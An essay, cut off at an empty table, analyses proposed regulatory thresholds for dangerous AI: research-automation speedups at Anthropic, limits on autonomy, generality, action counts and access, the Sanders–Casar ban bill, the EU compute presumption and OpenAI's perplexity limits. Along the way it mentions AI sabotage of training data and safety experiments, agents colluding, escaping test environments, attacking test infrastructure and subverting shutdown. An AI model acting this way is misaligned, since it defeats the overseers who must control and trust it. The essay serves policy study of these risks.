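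METR's research precursor may therefore be close. But METR reasoned in 2025 that a tenfold speed-up would require automating engineering almost completely, and it wrote in its November report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's staff may no longer check most code in detail, benchmark scores may overstate how fast the models improved, or the simple model may overstate how much faster researchers must be working. The published evidence doesn't show which.

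### A threshold that may already be behind

The same day, METR published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covering the August 2026 report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private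 report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

By early November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold is two, so the estimate cannot settle this disagreement. With that much uncertainty, a company that wants to delay a decision can choose a reasonable analysis that puts it just below the threshold.

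METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report. It agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automating research, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. It found Anthropic's survey of its own staff too small, and objected that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also warned that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it, which now appears to have happened.

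If crossing the threshold meant stopping development, July's models might have been a false alarm by METR's own estimate of the risk. The threshold has been more useful as an early warning, though the warning could come sooner. A doubling of the rate of progress is hard to distinguish from noise until it has lasted for many months. This one took a year to establish, and in that year Anthropic's models advanced about as far as they previously would have in two. The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues recommend take more than a year to prepare. Tests of individual tasks could give earlier warning, but Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete ones have begun to saturate, so they no longer show how much its models are improving.

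### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon, one of its new models, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

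AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic appears to have accelerated sharply, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor basis for a threshold. The difference may be real, since Anthropic may use its agents more effectively. But neither account is fully independent, because Google DeepMind assessed itself and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

The index could also have stayed steady because AI helped. If new ideas had become harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI. In late November the head of Google DeepMind called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

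Anthropic's July revision would exclude a laboratory that needs AI just to keep up its old pace. This makes sense for predicting runaway progress, because the pace might stay constant. But such a laboratory has still handed over much of its research, and it has the same difficulty checking that work as a laboratory that is accelerating.

### What the threshold catches and misses

A threshold on AI research has two large advantages over a limit on general autonomy. It applies where new capabilities first appear, inside the companies that build them and often months before release. It would also cause few false alarms among ordinary products. Only a handful of laboratories have enough computing power to change the overall pace of AI, so the threshold would not affect an agent that reconciles invoices or runs a shop.

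A threshold based on automating AI research wouldn't prevent AI from replacing human labor. Faster research would hasten that harm, but a pause at the threshold would still let companies use existing models for any work those models could already do. Ordinary research could also produce better office agents for years without ever doubling the pace of AI progress.

Sabotage is a more direct gap in this threshold. Speeding up a whole laboratory takes thousands of useful contributions, but one hidden flaw in the training data might be enough to give the next model a harmful goal. Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent could also falsify a safety experiment or fail to report another model's misconduct. METR also describes sabotage as a path to takeover that bypasses its two precursors.

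Anthropic covers this danger with a separate threshold, which requires only a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" in models with extensive access to sensitive systems. The danger from such a model depends as much on its disposition and the access its developer gives it as on its research skill.

Outsiders also find it very hard to enforce a threshold that depends on a company's internal progress. A regulator can test a released model for hacking, but it can't measure how fast a laboratory's research is progressing without confidential records. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the company concludes that it has crossed the research threshold. This gives the company a reason to conclude that it hasn't, although a trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal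 that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A law that gave inspectors regular access would be better, because they could follow the company's progress from the beginning.

### Does automating research require general competence?

So far, AI has accelerated research without being competent at everything. Models from the same generation that helped Anthropic double its pace lost money in all of Andon Labs' real businesses in December. AI research suits agents because it is digital, many experiments give quick results, and skilled people choose the goals and notice mistakes. An agent running a business alone has few of these advantages.

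Replacing the researchers would require much more. They have to decide which of many promising ideas deserves an expensive training run, recognize when a good score is misleading, and sometimes abandon a project after months of work. METR's November tests showed that agents were still poor at this kind of judgment. A system that could do all of this for years would have most of the planning and error recovery that make up general competence, even if it had never dealt with a supplier or customer.

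Anthropic's two criteria therefore differ in how narrow they are. A doubling of progress can happen while agents are still fairly specialized, and a regulator could act on it without restricting most other uses of AI. Once a model could replace every researcher, a test for AI research automation would probably identify many of the same systems as a test for general competence, so the narrower threshold would lose most of its advantage.

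## Limiting autonomy or generality instead of skill

Other proposals would restrict how many fields a system works in, whether it pursues goals, or how long it may act before a person checks on it, instead of limiting a particular skill such as AI research. All of them assume that a developer can remove one part of general autonomous competence and safely keep the rest.

### Where three properties meet

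Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist who helps lead the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system.

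A driverless car shows why the combination matters. A car that outdrove every human would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, and it could kill people. But it couldn't open a bank account, talk an engineer into copying its software or take an accountant's job, so it would pose almost no risk of loss of control. A limit on task length alone might rule out a truck that drives itself for ten hours. Aguirre would keep such vehicles under existing rules and exempt them from the extra liability he proposes for AGI.

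He assigns systems to tiers of regulation mostly by how many of the three properties they have. The tiers rely heavily on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
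| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch nobody can remove and other safeguards |
| 4 | Any model above a fixed limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Regulation of this kind takes years, so Aguirre would start with the courts. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

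Counting properties is a crude way to rank systems. In Aguirre's examples, MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it falls in tier 2 and needs the same audits as a chatbot with expert knowledge of medicine and law. Counting can also rank a system too low. Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, conceding that a single skill can be a serious hazard.

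A bigger difficulty is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In 2025 he listed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as weak in autonomy. The models behind the leading chatbots of late 2026 also run coding agents, and a fairly short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. By his definition, these models are already strong in autonomy, even when they only answer questions. General but passive expert systems, the most useful kind his tiers would permit, may therefore be rare in practice.

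### Narrow experts

Bengio and his co-authors would limit generality because, they argue, a specialist AI unskilled in persuasion and hacking can't escape by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a generalist AI that pursues no goals to write training data about the chosen field, then training the specialist on that data.

The argument covers only a specialist acting alone. Narrow agents with goals of their own might collude, without being programmed to, if they could achieve more together at people's expense. One agent might be good at finding security holes and another at writing persuasive messages. A regulator who tested 100 narrow agents one at a time would miss this collusion, and testing them together would mean checking 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

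The same paper warns that a narrow system might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Any exemption for narrow systems would therefore have to exclude AI research, so a limit on generality needs the research threshold as well.

Specialization can also limit a system's skill. Bengio and his co-authors explain that the leading systems are generalists because learning systems improve when they train on many subjects and can reason by analogy between them. For some tasks, this hardly matters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4, according to Aguirre. But he points out that even driving, nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough.

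Aguirre's compromise is to spend about half of a fixed computing budget on general training and the other half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its specialty and nearly human elsewhere. It would probably be a useful product, but it is a poor example of a narrow system because near-human general ability might include enough skill at planning and persuasion to be dangerous.

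### An AI without goals

Bengio and his co-authors think the safest AI would have no agency. They divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances (the actions open to a system). They claim an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and could do little except answer questions.

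In their account, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as possible is not, but it becomes goal-directed if its developers make it count one label twice as heavily as the rest. A language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed either, although developers usually give it goals in later training.

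The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated:

weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × 2^(−length in bits)

The machine answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder. One theory is that the folder is a duplicate, and another is that it is the only copy. Both fit the records equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the weight of the first, or 20 percent of the total. If deleting the only copy would be a disaster, the machine estimates a 20 percent chance of disaster, while a system that adopted only the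 likelier theory would estimate zero.

A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and block any action whose probability of harm exceeds a set limit. Bengio and his co-authors say the guardrail would have to be at least as intelligent as the agent it guards. They expect it to become more accurate with more computing power, because each question has one correct probability for the training to approach. They cite evidence that in current systems, by contrast, more computing power can make deception more likely.

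Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have another program carry out the answer, report the result to the AI and ask again. The paper acknowledges this and says technical safeguards cannot solve the problem without laws and treaties. The owner of an online shop would have an ordinary commercial reason to build such a loop, and a regulator who certified only the model would not have checked the resulting agent.

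It is also unclear whether anyone can build a Scientist AI on the necessary scale. When the proposal appeared in February 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to handle. In June 2025, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. In mid-2026, safety researchers were still describing a Scientist AI guardrail as a possibility rather than a tool that companies were using.

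### Limits on independent action

Other researchers would accept agents but restrict how independently they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels according to how much the model controls. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for the public. Applied to a firm's invoices, their levels look like this:

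| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarizes an invoice |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends the invoice to "pay" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Looks up the supplier's record |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Pursues a disputed invoice until it is settled |
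| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, by writing and running new code | Builds and runs its own payment system |

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out only the top level of autonomy, which they define as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that an agent with complete freedom to do this could override human control. Below that level, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

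They review product claims, surveys and earlier research, and give plausible reasons why risk should grow with autonomy, but they don't measure how much it grows. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people discovered the error by comparing different systems. The incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to keep agents from low-stakes work such as writing a program that sorts invoices.

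The top level is also a poor measure of danger. A weak model that writes and runs ten-line scripts without restrictions counts as fully autonomous, while a far more capable agent with email and a company credit card is rated one level lower, even though it could pay a programmer to write whatever code it needed. Coding agents, among the most popular AI products of 2026, routinely write and run new code, and whether the rule would ban them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint.

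*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. For example, if experience shows that every sequence of 49 actions carries a very low risk, then a sequence of 50 is probably acceptable too. Once regulators have enough experience with 50, they can allow 51. A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent can take, a proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

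Osogami prefers a limit on the number of actions to a limit on training compute because much of an agent's ability now comes from the computing it uses while it works. That computing is harder to measure, since agents can store results, share them or go on learning. Counting actions also doesn't require monitoring the whole world for signs of catastrophe. The count could leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as the words of an agent's private reasoning.

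The induction is very slow if regulators take it literally. Raising the limit from 1 action to 1,000, one at a time with a week of evidence for each, would take 19 years. Doubling the limit each week would take only ten weeks, but the last increase would allow runs almost 500 actions longer than any tested before. Nobody could test every sequence either, because an agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion sequences of ten. The evidence would be about the sequences that agents tend to choose, so it would have the same weaknesses as any disposition test.

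A developer could also make the count meaningless by defining actions broadly. If "run a program" is one action, an agent can write a program that sends a thousand emails and stay within its limit. Osogami replies that an agent isn't ready for release if nobody can ensure the safety of each action. Nobody seems able to ensure the safety of running arbitrary code, so this rule could exclude many of the coding agents that a strict reading of Mitchell and colleagues' rule would exclude.

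Osogami would count the joint actions of agents that work together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident. How well the limit works also depends on the person who resets the count. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day with a limit of 50 needs 40 checks a day, and after a few uneventful weeks the checker may approve each reset without reading what the agent did.

Still, these rules restrict how an agent is used without requiring the developer to make it less capable. A threshold on general competence would prohibit a model that can work alone for a week, whereas a company could use the same model for an hour at a time under Osogami's rule. For many jobs, that limit would be annoying but tolerable.

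### Limits on access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, also look beyond the model's abilities. They argue that capability thresholds for loss of control are not yet workable, because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what each consists of, how much is too much and how they combine. Until that changes, they recommend restricting three things that people can already control:

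- **Deployment context:** where an agent works and what it does there. Transcribing old military documents is much less risky than helping to choose military targets.
- **Affordances:** the means available to it, such as an internet connection or an email account.
- **Permissions:** what it may do with those means, such as drafting emails but not sending them.

An agent would get only the access its task requires, a principle long familiar in computer security. The strictest review would apply to critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research, where a malfunction could spread quickly and do severe damage.

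The July 2026 test incident shows the value of this approach. If AISI had allowed its agents to download tools only from an approved list and blocked them from sending anything out, Mythos 5's attack would have been much harder, regardless of the model's competence or disposition. AISI could tighten its controls afterward without deciding whether a model that capable should exist.

Access limits also rarely block harmless work when the task is narrow. An agent that migrates a database needs that database and perhaps a test server, so removing its access to everything else barely affects its work. Limiting access is harder for the online shop, because an agent that runs it for a year needs money, suppliers, customers and the freedom to deal with surprises. The agent needs most of the access that would help it escape in order to run the shop.

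Stix and colleagues themselves doubt that such limits will last long. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give more capable systems broader permissions in more important settings, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single failure could cause loss of control. Solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely, since an agent with good goals can still malfunction.

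### Why tools turn into agents

The dispute over whether people would settle for less autonomous AI is older than language models. In 2012 Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent agents, for neglecting what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which shows the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A much more powerful AI might likewise calculate which action would best serve a goal and then explain the options.

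Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that asking permission doesn't make a plan safe if people can't understand its consequences. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but few people could judge a superhuman plan for an economy.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that requires a person to approve every step, because the approvals slow the work down. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

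If a job has 100 steps and each needs two minutes of a person's attention, using a tool takes more than three hours of human work. An agent that needs only one two-minute check at the end saves nearly all of that time. The saving disappears if the agent makes so many mistakes that someone has to check every step. Aguirre says that general AI remained tool-like for several years largely because it wasn't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. On this view, tools become harder to sell as AI becomes more reliable.

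Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialized services could together do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, including developing new services. Each service would complete a limited task and then stop. For example, one service could design a building, another could check the design and a third could price it, and no single system would need broad goals.

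The market has mostly moved as Gwern predicted. According to Aguirre, AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent". Early that year, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, but by 2026 there was a shared protocol for payments by agents. OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate its user's computer, and its offshoots grew faster than any earlier open-source project, despite obvious security problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competition between companies and between countries selects for systems with more agency, and the products of the following two years fit that claim well.

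Drexler was partly right. Coding agents often divide a job among helpers that each do a limited task and stop. But the same general model usually runs all of them, so the helpers don't have specialized knowledge. Tools have also survived where the work is narrow, as in predicting protein shapes, and worries about reliability and security still slow the adoption of agents.

Agents won't necessarily outcompete tools. Gwern describes a market in which nobody pays for the danger an agent creates, and Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change that. If insuring an agent cost more than its owner saved in wages, tools would sell well. But agents would still give an advantage to any company or country that stayed outside the rules.

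### Narrower, or only redrawn?

Aguirre's model is hardly narrower than a threshold on general autonomous competence, because his third tier covers almost the same systems. It excludes driverless cars and protein predictors, but so would any general threshold that required competence at many kinds of long task. His model improves on a single threshold by setting lighter duties for systems with one or two of the properties, which gives developers a legal reason to build those instead.

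Limits on independent action and access don't depend on deciding which models are dangerous. Two companies can use the same model under different rules, one for bookkeeping with a person approving each payment and the other for research with no internet connection. These limits ban far fewer useful systems than a general threshold would, and they reduce the damage from misjudging a model's disposition. They are probably the best approach in this group for the agents of 2026, which are useful long before they can be trusted.

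Limiting an agent's autonomy does little to prevent the replacement of human labor. An employer who replaces accountants with agents will grant every permission the work requires, and each permission may be reasonable on its own. Limits on use also work only if someone controls the copy of the model being used. A company that rents out its model can cut off a customer who removes the safeguards, but anyone who downloads published weights can give the agent whatever access they like. A regulator therefore still has to ask what the model could do without any limits before a developer publishes its weights.

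## Two 2026 proposals to cap general capability

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would limit models' general capability before anyone decides what access to give them. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI, although there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They suggested tracking this by how well a model predicts text, but did not specify a limit.

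### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate), defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of fields or tasks, or that someone can easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

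The first definition sets a threshold for general competence, and it is a low threshold for superintelligence. Researchers usually reserve that word for AI far beyond the best human experts, and use "AGI" for AI that only matches people. The second definition is closer to the harm, because it would exempt a system that is good at everything except taking control.

The bill also contains narrow thresholds. Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it defines a "precursor" trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban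 on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders' office also includes subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw.

Combining general and narrow thresholds reduces misses, because a dangerous system is missed only if every threshold fails to catch it, but it also increases false alarms. Suppose each of six tests catches half of all dangerous systems and wrongly stops 10 percent of harmless ones, and that the tests err independently. Stopping every system that fails at least one test would catch 98 percent of the dangerous systems and wrongly stop 47 percent of the harmless ones.

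Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Applying the wording to GPT-6 Astra

Sanders announced his plan for a ban on September 3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill appeared three weeks later, and if Brockman was right, the model might already have met its first definition.

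| What the bill covers | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Finishes week-long programming tasks, but only 20.8 percent of freelance projects | Depends on the people and tasks chosen |
| Could disempower humanity | A later version lost money in all five businesses it ran | Very probably not |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Much of this research is programming of the kind it does well | Probably |
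| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of simulated exercises | Probably |
| Can subvert shutdown commands | Can write and run programs by itself | Depends on whether ability alone counts |

The first row is the hardest to decide. Astra surpasses the average adult at many tasks, since an average adult can't write software, draft a contract or read Portuguese, but it compares much less well with the best specialist in each field. The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of comparison group. OpenAI's models do far better on the office tasks in GDPval than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so either side of a dispute could cite a respectable benchmark.

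The clause on easy modification broadens the definition further. A developer would have to know what its model could do after a week of retraining, or inside a program that nobody had written yet. This makes sense as a precaution, since people do turn chatbots into agents, but testing the model as it stands could never show that the model was legal.

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. They would have to infer it from component tests, such as those for self-sustenance, and Astra seems well short of passing these. But "undermining" a government could mean something much easier than overthrowing one. A model that forged convincing orders from a federal agency might count as undermining the government, though it posed no threat to humanity.

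A ban on the ability to resist shutdown could cover almost every coding agent, because an agent that can edit files can probably edit the file that would switch it off. If the ban covers only agents that actually resist shutdown, it depends on a test of disposition, and a capable agent may recognize that it is being tested.

Prosecutors would probably rely on the narrow traits, because it is easier to show that a model hacked a computer than that it is as capable as humanity. The general definitions would then serve mainly as a backstop for dangers missing from the list, which is a sensible role for a general threshold. Unfortunately, the drafters apparently set no minimum level of ability for the narrow traits, and so lost much of the advantage of using them. A model that automates a small part of AI research could violate the bill as surely as one that replaces a whole laboratory.

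### The dispute over the bill

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. He also argues that, by the sponsors' own account, it would outlaw existing AI. When they introduced the bill, they said current models could already get around restrictions to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits the bill lists. It is debatable whether a doubling of the pace of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen observes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

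The sponsors might accept this as a description of their purpose, since they want to pause advanced development and cite the abilities of current models as a reason. In that case the bill covers existing models intentionally, but it should then distinguish between research on more capable systems and ordinary use of the systems people already have. A ban on possession would close the loophole for published weights. It would also make criminals of people who never trained anything, and could reach a small business with a downloaded coding model.

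Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer could be guilty without being sure that its model had exceeded a limit. That would be reasonable for a clear limit, such as how much of a pathogen a laboratory may hold, but it is harsh when experts can't agree on whether a model has exceeded the limit. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

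The argument for the bill is that waiting for a precise line may be more dangerous than using an imprecise one. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, Sanders asks whether anyone wants a superintelligence that could act independently of human control. Some of the bill's supporters work in the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If they are right, banning some harmless products would be a minor harm by comparison. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Republican-controlled Congress.

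### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

In November, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called the bill an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes. It would leave out the comparison with human performance, so nobody would have to decide whether Astra matches an average adult or a Nobel laureate.

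The term "recursive self-improvement" would still need a definition. According to Reason, the September bill uses it once and never defines it. Congress could define it by results, for example as AI that doubles the pace of progress. But Anthropic has struggled to word such a threshold in its own policy. A regulator would also need the kind of confidential records that METR saw but could not publish.

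Congress could instead regulate how models are trained. A law might prohibit a company from letting AI agents choose, launch and approve the training of a new model without a named person's consent at each stage. Inspectors could check this from logs and interviews without measuring any model's capability. A company could comply by having someone approve everything unread, but the law could also require that person to explain each decision. This approach gives up general competence as the legal test but regulates the activity most likely to increase it quickly, which seems to me a worthwhile tradeoff.

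### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already includes general competence in its legal definitions. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the Act, such a model poses "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This wording is no easier to apply than the American wording, so the Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

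A developer can estimate this before training begins. For a standard language model, the total is roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

A token is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

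A model that crosses the line is still legal, but its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the line, using evidence such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Lawmakers can use a crude measure here because a false alarm means only some work and delay for the developer, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill the developer could cease to exist.

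Training compute is becoming a worse measure, though. In early December 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, relayed a statement by Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10²⁶ as their threshold for frontier models, so some of the world's best models could fall below it. Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which is the European figure.

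That would help only for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models. Lowering it repeatedly would keep up with these gains but would gradually bring more ordinary developers under the limit.

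### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure of the model itself in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built a broader policy on that measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Altman and Brockman propose that limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people should change over time, and that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared, because a cautious company otherwise falls behind.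 OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment.

But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since Pachocki published OpenAI's confidential measurements to start the discussion. For now, though, a company could endorse the whole essay without changing its plans.

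### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator shows it text it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* it gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = [1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)]^(1/*N*)

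Suppose a model is given the words "The bakery" and the text continues "sells fresh bread daily". If each word is one token and the model assigns these four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.8.

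Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this figure, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A lower loss is better. The loss is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second.

Prediction is equivalent to compression. A computer needs one bit to store a word with a probability of 1/2, but three bits for a word with a probability of 1/8. The first model could therefore store the four words in 8 bits and the second in 6. Pachocki describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor.

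Perplexity might track general ability because people write about almost everything they do. A model has to multiply to predict what follows "17 × 24 =". Understanding the position helps it predict the next move in a record of a chess game, and finding the bug helps it predict a programmer's correction. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, reducing its loss further may require more understanding.

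According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers this measure because it summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also take this measurement before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which may carry its own risks.

Pachocki has suggested that a new danger might begin when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities at that level, though he doesn't know which ones. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. One or two more improvements of that size would bring OpenAI into the range.

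But average loss can hide a large gain in an important skill. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on long-term planning, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. The model has become much better at planning, but its average loss falls by only 0.0004, which anyone watching the loss would probably miss.

### Anthropic's figures

On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki for releasing the data and published Anthropic's own losses. He set them beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR had used to estimate the company's pace. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

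| Developer and model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
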